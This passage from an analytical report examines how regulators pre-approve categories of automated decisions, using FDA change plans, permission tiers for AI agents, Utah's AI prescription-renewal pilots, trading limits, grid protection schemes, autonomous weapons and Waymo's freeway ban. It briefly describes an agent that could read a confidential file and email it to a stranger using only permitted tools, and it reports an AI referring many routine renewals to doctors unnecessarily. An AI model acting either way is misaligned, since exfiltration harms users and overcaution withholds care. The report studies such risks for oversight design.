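- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

A plan cannot change the device's intended use. It should generally not change the indications for use either (the condition and patients the device is for), because the FDA would find it hard to judge such changes in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the latest version of the guidance also includes a flowchart and covers when a change still requires a new submission.

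One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. The FDA first authorised it for one camera, with a plan to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer could add two suitable phones without a new submission. It would need one to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan doesn't mention, or to offer the software directly to patients, which creates risks that nobody has assessed.

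A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. For that reason alone, it needs a new submission. This strictness makes sense because the FDA never sees the test results before the update goes out and has only the agreed method to rely on. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product.

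### Tiers of risk for AI agents

An AI agent that uses tools might search a database, write an email and make a payment in the course of one task. It chooses the steps as it goes, so nobody can list them beforehand. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on the problem and proposed matching the type of approval to the risk of each action:

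| Risk | Actions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading information of little sensitivity | The agent acts under a narrow permission, and software logs the action |
| Medium | Operations between the two extremes | The server that holds the resource checks both the agent and the user |
| High | External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions, releases of software into live use | The person who owns the task approves again |

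The low tier is a form of pre-approval with records for later review, while the high tier requires case-by-case approval. Surapani and colleagues based the proposal on a reading of the literature and did not test whether the tiers prevent harm.

The high tier is too coarse for a system that handles many transactions. A company whose agent makes 5,000 small refunds a day cannot ask a person to approve each one, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to approve mechanically. Their example of a travel-booking agent suggests a better definition. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the permission covers that destination and date, up to $1,500. When the agent finds a flight for $847, software checks the charge against those limits before the payment goes through. A regulator could likewise pre-approve refunds up to a set amount, paid only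 to the card used for the purchase, and reserve human approval for the rest.

Permissions also need to expire differently for agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that an action may be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth, because the user may have changed the instructions or the task may be finished. A fixed expiry time, such as midnight, doesn't account for this, so the permission should end when the task does.

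### How definitions fail

A category is too broad if it treats different cases alike. Two of the kidney rules would take a kidney off the list if a biopsy found scarring in more than 10% of its filtering units. They treat a kidney with 12% scarring the same as one with 40%, and the audit flagged both rules for reversal. Missing data can also widen a category. The high-creatinine rule applies to kidneys with a good risk score and to those with no recorded score, so it treats an unscored kidney as if its score were good.

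Agents can exceed the purpose of a broad approval without breaking its terms. If a user lets an agent read files and send email, the agent could read a confidential file and email its contents to a stranger, using only permitted actions. Approving each tool separately cannot prevent this, so the definition of what is approved has to account for sequences of actions, for example by requiring fresh approval for any outside message after the agent has opened a confidential file.

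If the category is too narrow, people waste time reviewing safe cases. If a regulator accepted only dual certification, reviewers in the kidney study would have had to consider 4,453 kidneys instead of 1,393. The narrower category did have a lower average loss from errors, at 0.135 per kidney against 0.143, but that comparison used a more powerful computer model in place of human reviewers. Human reviewers get tired, so tripling their workload might erase the advantage.

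Definitions can also be narrow by accident. One of the kidney rules applies only to organs recovered up to 2019. It helped describe the historical data but cannot match any kidney recovered today. An auditor who checked only the rule's medical logic might miss this and approve it.

People may also relabel cases to make them fit the category. Suppose a clinic earns a fee for each automated renewal, and the category allows any renewal "at the same dose". A patient who now needs 20 milligrams a day instead of 10 doesn't qualify. But if the clinic issues a second prescription for 10 milligrams and renews both, each renewal meets the condition, and the patient's dose has doubled without review. Limiting the total daily dose prevents this.

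People could manipulate the kidney rules in similar ways if anyone put them into use. Two of the rules are nearly identical, except that one covers creatinine up to 1.675 milligrams per decilitre and keeps the kidney on the list, while the other covers higher readings and removes it. An organisation that wanted to offer a kidney to a favoured hospital could time the final blood sample to try to get the reading it needed. Both rules also require that the donor had no coronary angiogram, a heart scan that doctors can choose whether to order.

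A regulator can make relabelling harder by taking inputs from someone with no stake in the result, such as the laboratory that ran the blood test. It can also look for an unusual number of cases just inside a threshold. If readings of 1.68 became common and readings of 1.67 became rare soon after the rules took effect, the auditor would have good reason to examine the samples.

### When the model changes

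An update can change a system's decisions even when the definition stays the same. Suppose the renewal software has an error rate of 1% for all patients, and 2,000 of its 20,000 daily renewals are for people over 80. It makes 200 errors a day, 20 of them in this older group. A new version has an error rate of 0.5% for younger patients and 3% for the over-80s. Total errors fall to 150 a day, so the update would pass a test of the overall error rate, even though errors among the over-80s have tripled to 60.

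In a subtler example from the FDA, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the false-alarm rate and the share of emergencies detected are both unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. If the manufacturer released the model without advertising the ability, the model would still behave differently, and the two measures in the plan would not reveal it. The FDA's broader rule is that significant changes outside a plan are likely to need a new submission, but this would help only if someone noticed the change.

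Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. If an alarm detects 95% of emergencies and each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, it could detect only 90% after five updates, even though every update passed its test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original. If each version could be at most one point worse than the original, the detection rate could not fall below 94%.

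Some changes happen outside the operator's control. A hospital may rent a model from a developer that updates it remotely, or an agent may depend on a tool whose behaviour no longer matches its description. For tools, Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and a digital fingerprint of the description, and rechecking the permission whenever either changes. Approval of a rented model should similarly require the developer to give notice of updates and keep the approved version available until the operator has tested the new one.

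A fixed model can also become outdated. In the study, the share of kidneys that anyone accepted fell from 79% in 2016–2019 to 64% in 2023–2025. Pollack and colleagues included the year of recovery in their models to allow for such shifts, but a rule fitted to past years cannot account for later changes. An approval should therefore expire after a fixed period even if nobody has changed the software, and to renew it, the operator should have to test the category on recent cases.

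## Testing a category before individual review ends

Before a regulator stops requiring approval of each output in a category, it can have people check every output at first, then relax the checks in stages. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, interviews patients who want a renewal and decides whether they should have one. Utah normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption.

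Doctronic got a waiver from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to waive rules temporarily for companies testing AI. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The system went live in January 2026.

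### The agreement with Doctronic

The exemption covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 192 listed drugs, including vitamins, antihistamines, antidepressants and blood thinners. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI cannot change the treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

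A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a service that holds records of filled prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

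Doctronic's safety plan, attached to the agreement as Schedule B, has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is case-by-case approval, and phase three is batch pre-approval with a delayed audit. In Schedule B, the figure of 250 refers to patients across all drugs combined, though some accounts of the pilot apply it to each class of drug. For phase two, Schedule B requires physicians to review all cases but sets no deadline, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of them.

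Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report covering how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, any complaints, and a random selection of redacted cases. Before the interview begins, the company must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and that they can complain directly to the Office. Direct complaints matter because Doctronic only has to report the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient hospitalized with a bleed may never think to tell the company that renewed the drug.

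Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its exemption. The Office needs this power because Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach before the pilot moves on. In a later, stricter pilot, Legion, another company renewing prescriptions with AI, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

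Setting a pass mark in advance lets the company know what it has to achieve and stops officials from talking themselves into accepting a disappointing result. Without one, Doctronic's progress depends on what the Office considers safe enough at the time.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

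The percentages have different bases, so it is easier to follow what would happen to 1,000 requests at the same rates:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

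The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on 848 requests out of 1,000, or about 85%.

The 91% figure is a better measure of agreement than the 97% figure, although Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) put the 97% first and called the review "very reasonable". The second physician only saw cases in which the first had objected, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If both physicians had objected to 9% of cases at random, without reading any of them, they would both have objected to the same case only 0.8% of the time, and the AI would have scored over 99%.

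*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, states that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This may be true, but checking it would require a second physician to read a random sample of all the cases, including those the first had approved.

Neither figure would have met Legion's 98% standard. That doesn't make Doctronic's system dangerous, since asking for more information isn't the same as finding an error. Doctronic also rated the risk in each disagreement, and none of the cases it had reported after about three months was rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the 22 requests on which both physicians wanted more information are the concern in phase two, when the renewal would already be at the pharmacy. They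 make up 3% of the AI's recommended renewals. At that rate, an operator issuing 20,000 renewals a day would have 600 such cases daily.

By the same point, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the Office. This is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician had approved every renewal before the patient could take the medication. The useful evidence from phase one is which renewals the physicians stopped or questioned.

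Excessive caution is the less serious mistake, though it sends about 9% of all patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI then renewed prescriptions in all 87 cases that it had referred unnecessarily, about one in nine of its renewals would be cases it had previously declined. The agreement rate for the old setting wouldn't apply to them. Physicians should review the newly eligible cases before the renewals are issued, even if the pilot has already covered its 250 patients.

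### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose that phase one ends with no serious errors at all. If the true rate of serious error is p, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 reviews, p is about 1.2%. A system that makes a serious error in one renewal in 84 would still get through phase one without a serious error 5% of the time.

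| Reviews with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a day in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 48 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 2 |

The middle row gives the most that phases one and two could show together if only one renewal is counted per patient. Some patients will have several renewals, but these are not fully independent tests, because a gap in one patient's medical history can cause errors in all of them.

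Thirty thousand reviews would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each and cost $300,000 at $200 an hour. That is a lot for a small pilot, but an operator with 20,000 renewals a day produces that many decisions in a day and a half, so a regulator could reasonably require the reviews before letting a system run at that scale. For an early test of a new system, 250 reviews are suitable, and the number should rise as volume grows.

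Even the 1.2% figure assumes that the physicians catch every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2% even when they find none. They also judge each case on the information the AI collected, so if a patient forgets to mention a recent diagnosis and the AI doesn't ask, the physician reading the transcript may find nothing wrong.

The drugs listed in Schedule C differ too much for one count to cover them all. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug, and most patients will probably be taking a few common ones. If only seven patients take a drug that prevents clotting, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 35% even if all seven reviews are clean. Schedule C has nine classes of drugs. Requiring 300 clean reviews in each class would lower that limit to 1%, and the 2,700 reviews would take physicians 135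 hours. The mistaken version of the agreement, which had a separate count for each class, would have been better on this point.

Pass marks have the same weakness when the sample is small. For Legion to exceed 98% on 250 requests, physicians can disagree with it on at most four. A system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck. The second test, with 1,000 requests and a higher mark, is much harder to pass by luck.

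Ordinary patients' cases also won't show what happens when someone tries to deceive the system. An outside team that attacked it found possible weaknesses. The Office judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Any test of a category should include a deliberate attack of this kind, because the first 250 patients may not include a fraudulent one.

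### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after it started. They also argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

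The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that phase two would begin only after phase one had proved consistently safe. They also objected that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that it did so a month later, on 21 May, when the members present, including two who hadn't signed the letter, ratified it unanimously.

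Doctronic's answer was much the same as the state's. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) that the company was "participating in the process as designed". Others took the board's side. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and made several further objections:

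- Physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends.
- Human review starts as a check on every case and turns into an occasional one.
- There is little independent evidence that such systems are safe in real use.
- Patients may be unable to find out who is responsible for a mistake.

The five months of data partly answer the first of these, the charge of rubber-stamping. Physicians who were approving mechanically would not have questioned 9% of the recommended renewals or called 31% of the referrals too cautious. The evidence would be stronger if someone had slipped known errors into the queue, and a physician may well read less carefully in the second year than in a closely watched pilot.

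The phase one data can't settle the objection to occasional review, which the design is meant to lead to. Whether occasional review is acceptable depends on how rare serious errors are, and phase one is too small to show that. The state's reply has the same gap, because full physician review during phase one is a good reason not to suspend that phase but doesn't justify beginning phase two.

Public Citizen was right in May about the lack of independent evidence. The company's own physicians had reviewed its product, and the company had graded the disagreements. The state has since started an outside evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data. The Office also lacked robust evidence of benefit by spring, as it acknowledged, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Without them, nobody can weigh the errors against the harm prevented for patients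 who would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

The board's main clinical point is that reassessing a patient depends on information the AI may not have. Board chair Alan Smith added in May that an AI's reading is only as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but does not reliably show kidney function or why a specialist recently stopped a drug. The Office conceded much of this in its memorandum of 6 May. It accepted that the pilot treats long-term illness, for which a full medical record is most useful.

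The Office considered requiring either access to the record or a free telehealth visit. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend one of these and note the reason if a patient declined both. A strict rule would have excluded some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only their own records.

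The Office also argued, less convincingly, that a full record would add little safety because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which recent test results matter most. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring current laboratory values for two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, and a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. So the list did contain such drugs, even though it had passed both the company's review and the state's. Outside clinicians found the problem by reading the list, months before a count of patients could have revealed it.

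Data could not resolve the complaint about consultation or the question of responsibility. On consultation, the Office has since formed a working group with the board and asked for its help in assessing about 40 proposals for new pilots. Responsibility depended on the wording of Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

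### The pilots added in October 2026

Utah went ahead with more pilots despite the dispute. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) listed three new pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported that all three could eventually run without human review. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

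The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI chooses a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose. Nolla Health runs it with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because there is no record of how the patient tolerated the drug. But acne is a far narrower category than 192 drugs for dozens of conditions, so reviewers would learn more about it from the same number of reviews.

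Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), corrects several faults in Doctronic's. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it must show the Office its terms of service before launch. Auditors vetted by the Office can receive patient data, with names removed, to validate the results. These auditors are presumably among the outside evaluators announced in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

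The contract's 12 months also start on the day customers can use the product. Doctronic's year began at signing, so more than two months of it passed before the system went live. That year ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months.

At last report, seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare found Doctronic still in phase one, with physicians approving every renewal. Reaching the agreed count of 250 patients in that time would take little more than one patient a day, so either few people had used the system or the Office was keeping it in phase one past that count. If the Office was keeping it there, it was right to do so, because both physicians had wanted more information about 3% of the renewals the AI was ready to send.

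## Setting operating limits and withdrawing an approval

If nobody checks individual outputs in advance, something else must stop the system when it goes wrong. Operating limits are bounds that software or hardware enforces while the system runs. When the system reaches one, it must stop or hand over to a person.

Suppose pharmacists normally query 1% of automated renewals, and the software counts the queries in each batch of 500. One day a corrupted drug list makes every renewal wrong, and pharmacists notice enough of the errors to query 6%. If the system halts at 15 queries, and pharmacists respond within the half-hour or so that a batch takes, it will almost certainly stop within the first batch. At $5,000 per error, 500 bad renewals do $2.5 million of harm, compared with $100 million for a full day's 20,000.

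On normal days, a limit of 15 would halt the system by chance about once every four months. A limit of 10 would halt it more than once a day, and staff would soon learn to restart the system without checking it. But a limit of 15 is slow to catch a small fault. If a fault raised the query rate only to 2%, the system would issue an average of about 6,000 renewals before it halted.

The limit must also specify what the system does while it waits for a person. A prescription renewal can sit in a doctor's queue overnight, but a car at 65 miles an hour can't just switch itself off, and a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the road before taking the wheel. When a system produces an output in milliseconds, a person can only decide whether to restart it after it has stopped.

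### Limits on automated trading

American stockbrokers have had to enforce limits of this kind since 2011. The market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. It requires several controls, as set out in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the document in which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it:

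| Subject | What the broker's controls must do |
|---|---|
| Capital and credit | Block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset threshold |
| Errors | Block orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates |
| Legal restrictions | Block orders that break rules applying before entry, or that the customer may not place |
| Access | Let only authorised people use the trading systems |
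| Surveillance | Send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately |

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so a customer in a hurry can't loosen them. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The SEC lets each broker choose its own thresholds. This makes sense because a limit suited to a large bank would be useless for a firm with $5 million in capital, but it also means that a broker can set a limit too high or leave it unconnected to any control. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of recent findings by the industry's self-regulatory body, reports that firms still fail to set reasonable limits on orders.

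### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares when its order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares as they traded, so it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router but left Power Peg on its servers and didn't retest it.

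In late July 2012, Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The signal that had once started Power Peg now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked properly. The eighth kept sending orders on behalf of customers whose orders had already been filled, because Power Peg no longer had a counter to stop it.

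Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the router was still running, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

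In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even if an automatic cut-off had taken a minute to work, the unwanted position would have been about $150 million and the loss, if proportional, about $10 million.

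The final check has to come after the last component that can introduce an error. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, although the router's main function was to turn one order into many.

Knight's reviews missed this gap. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by accidentally using test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A list of controls proves little about what they would stop, so a regulator should ask an applicant to show that the system halts when given a fault in a test environment.

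### Cancelling mistaken trades

Exchanges can undo some trading errors. Under American exchanges' rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, a firm can ask for a review soon after the trade. Officials then compare the trade's price with a reference price, such as the price of the last trade before the error. If the difference is large enough, the exchange can cancel the trade for both sides.

Whether a trade can be cancelled depends mainly on its price, and a firm can't cancel one merely because it was unintended. Knight had bought and sold most of its unwanted shares at prices too close to normal for the trades to be cancelled. The firms on the other side had traded in good faith, and many would have gone on to resell the shares or buy others. Cancelling their trades would have moved part of Knight's loss to them. This risk to other firms is also why requests to cancel have to come quickly.

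This remedy depends on features that few other fields share. An exchange has a record of both parties and authority over them, shares of the same stock are interchangeable, and the money usually doesn't change hands until at least the next business day. Card networks can reverse a payment in a similar way. But nobody can take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed, and a family wrongly refused a benefit may have lost its home by the time the back payment arrives. In such fields, the limits have to prevent more of the harm because less of it can be undone.

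### Disconnecting power plants automatically

Power grids have long relied on automatic decisions that nobody has time to approve. Suppose a power station sends 1,000 megawatts to a city over two lines, and each can safely carry 700. If lightning knocks out one line, the other has to carry the whole 1,000 and may fail as well. A remedial action scheme detects the loss and disconnects 300 megawatts of generation within a fraction of a second. Other schemes disconnect customers. Engineers work out the trigger and the response in advance, so the scheme amounts to a very small approved category.

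A scheme can fail by doing nothing when it should act, or by disconnecting a healthy plant. Suppose a detector makes each mistake in 1% of disturbances. If either of two independent detectors can trigger the scheme, the chance of a missed emergency falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2%. Requiring both to agree reverses the two figures. With three detectors and a majority vote, each mistake happens in about 0.03% of disturbances. A payment system or a hospital alarm could use the same arrangement, provided the detectors don't share a faulty source of data.

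*PRC-012-2* (2023), a grid reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), governs these schemes in North America. Before a new or functionally modified scheme goes into service, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid in that area, and resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds. Planners re-evaluate every scheme at least once every five years, because new power stations or lines can make an old response useless or harmful.

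The standard generally requires a scheme to keep protecting the grid when a single component fails. It exempts "limited impact" schemes, which could not contribute to a cascading blackout or similar collapse by failing or by acting at the wrong time. The exemption therefore depends on the worst a scheme could do, and a good record does not qualify a scheme for it.

After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. It must determine whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether the response solved the problem and whether it caused damage elsewhere on the grid. The analysis is compulsory even if everything seems to have gone well, which is practical because schemes operate rarely. The operator of a renewal system could not fully investigate 20,000 outputs a day, but it could investigate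 every halt.

Henneberg and Erwin report in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had called some earlier standards "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, partly because they gave responsibilities to the wrong bodies. FERC approved the replacement in its *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). The new standard created a single review programme for the whole continent, according to a supporting statement by FERC (2017).

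### Weapons that fire under supervision

A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have seconds to respond to each. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy for weapons that can respond that quickly. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

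The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The weapon may target only military equipment.

The exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement approval and rigorous testing. Like other autonomous weapons, they must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from their operator. These limits make the exemption easier to defend, but "materiel" covers more than it seems to, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew on board.

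During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a battery of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working.

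The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the battery lacked the communications that might have given it a wider view of the airspace. Human approval added little here because the crew were working from the same wrong classification as the machine. Narrower criteria or an order to hold fire near the routes of returning aircraft would have been a better safeguard.

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires another senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but unlike retrospective authorisation, the waiver is given in advance. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these rules work because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

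The rules are also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text may need to check for a newer version. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter asking how a rapid revision would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians, and warning against shorter testing.

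### Records that explain a failure

A log is useful only if an investigator can work out from it why the system acted. For each output, it should record the inputs, the software version, the rule that made the case eligible, the limits in force and the exact time. It should also record refusals, halts and human overrides. Knight had plenty of data on 1 August, but its staff couldn't trace the positions in the account to their source in time to act.

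Storage limits rarely justify keeping less data. At 50 kilobytes per renewal, a system that issues 20,000 renewals a day produces one gigabyte of records daily. It is harder to keep the operator from altering the records, but the regulator can address this by requiring an independent custodian to hold a copy.

Congress may require something similar for weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses reveal faults before anyone is hurt, as happened with driverless cars in California.

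### California's freeway bar on Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

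The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing but still let it operate on city streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The agency therefore withdrew only part of an approved category, whereas in 2023 it suspended all driverless operations by Cruise, a rival that had also failed to report a crash fully.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything at the Route 101 site, and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. The company has also found, in its published safety analyses, that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

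Both the DMV and Waymo could be right. An overall crash rate is an average, and a car can be much safer than a human driver on most roads while handling closed lanes badly. The lack of injuries is only mildly reassuring, since a car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people the first time it hits anyone.

The general safety record does count against a wider ban. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway, moving their passengers into other cars will cause some injuries. But a ban limited to construction zones could not be relied on, because the cars had failed to recognise those zones. Software can reliably keep the cars off freeways because freeways are on the map. A regulator who narrows a category needs to choose a boundary that the faulty system can still detect.

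The DMV's order applied only in California, although Waymo's cars may make the same mistake elsewhere. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so passengers outside California depended on the company's own decision. Regulators that approve the same system could agree in advance to tell each other about any suspension and to review their own approvals within a few days.

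### Suspension, expiry and reinstatement

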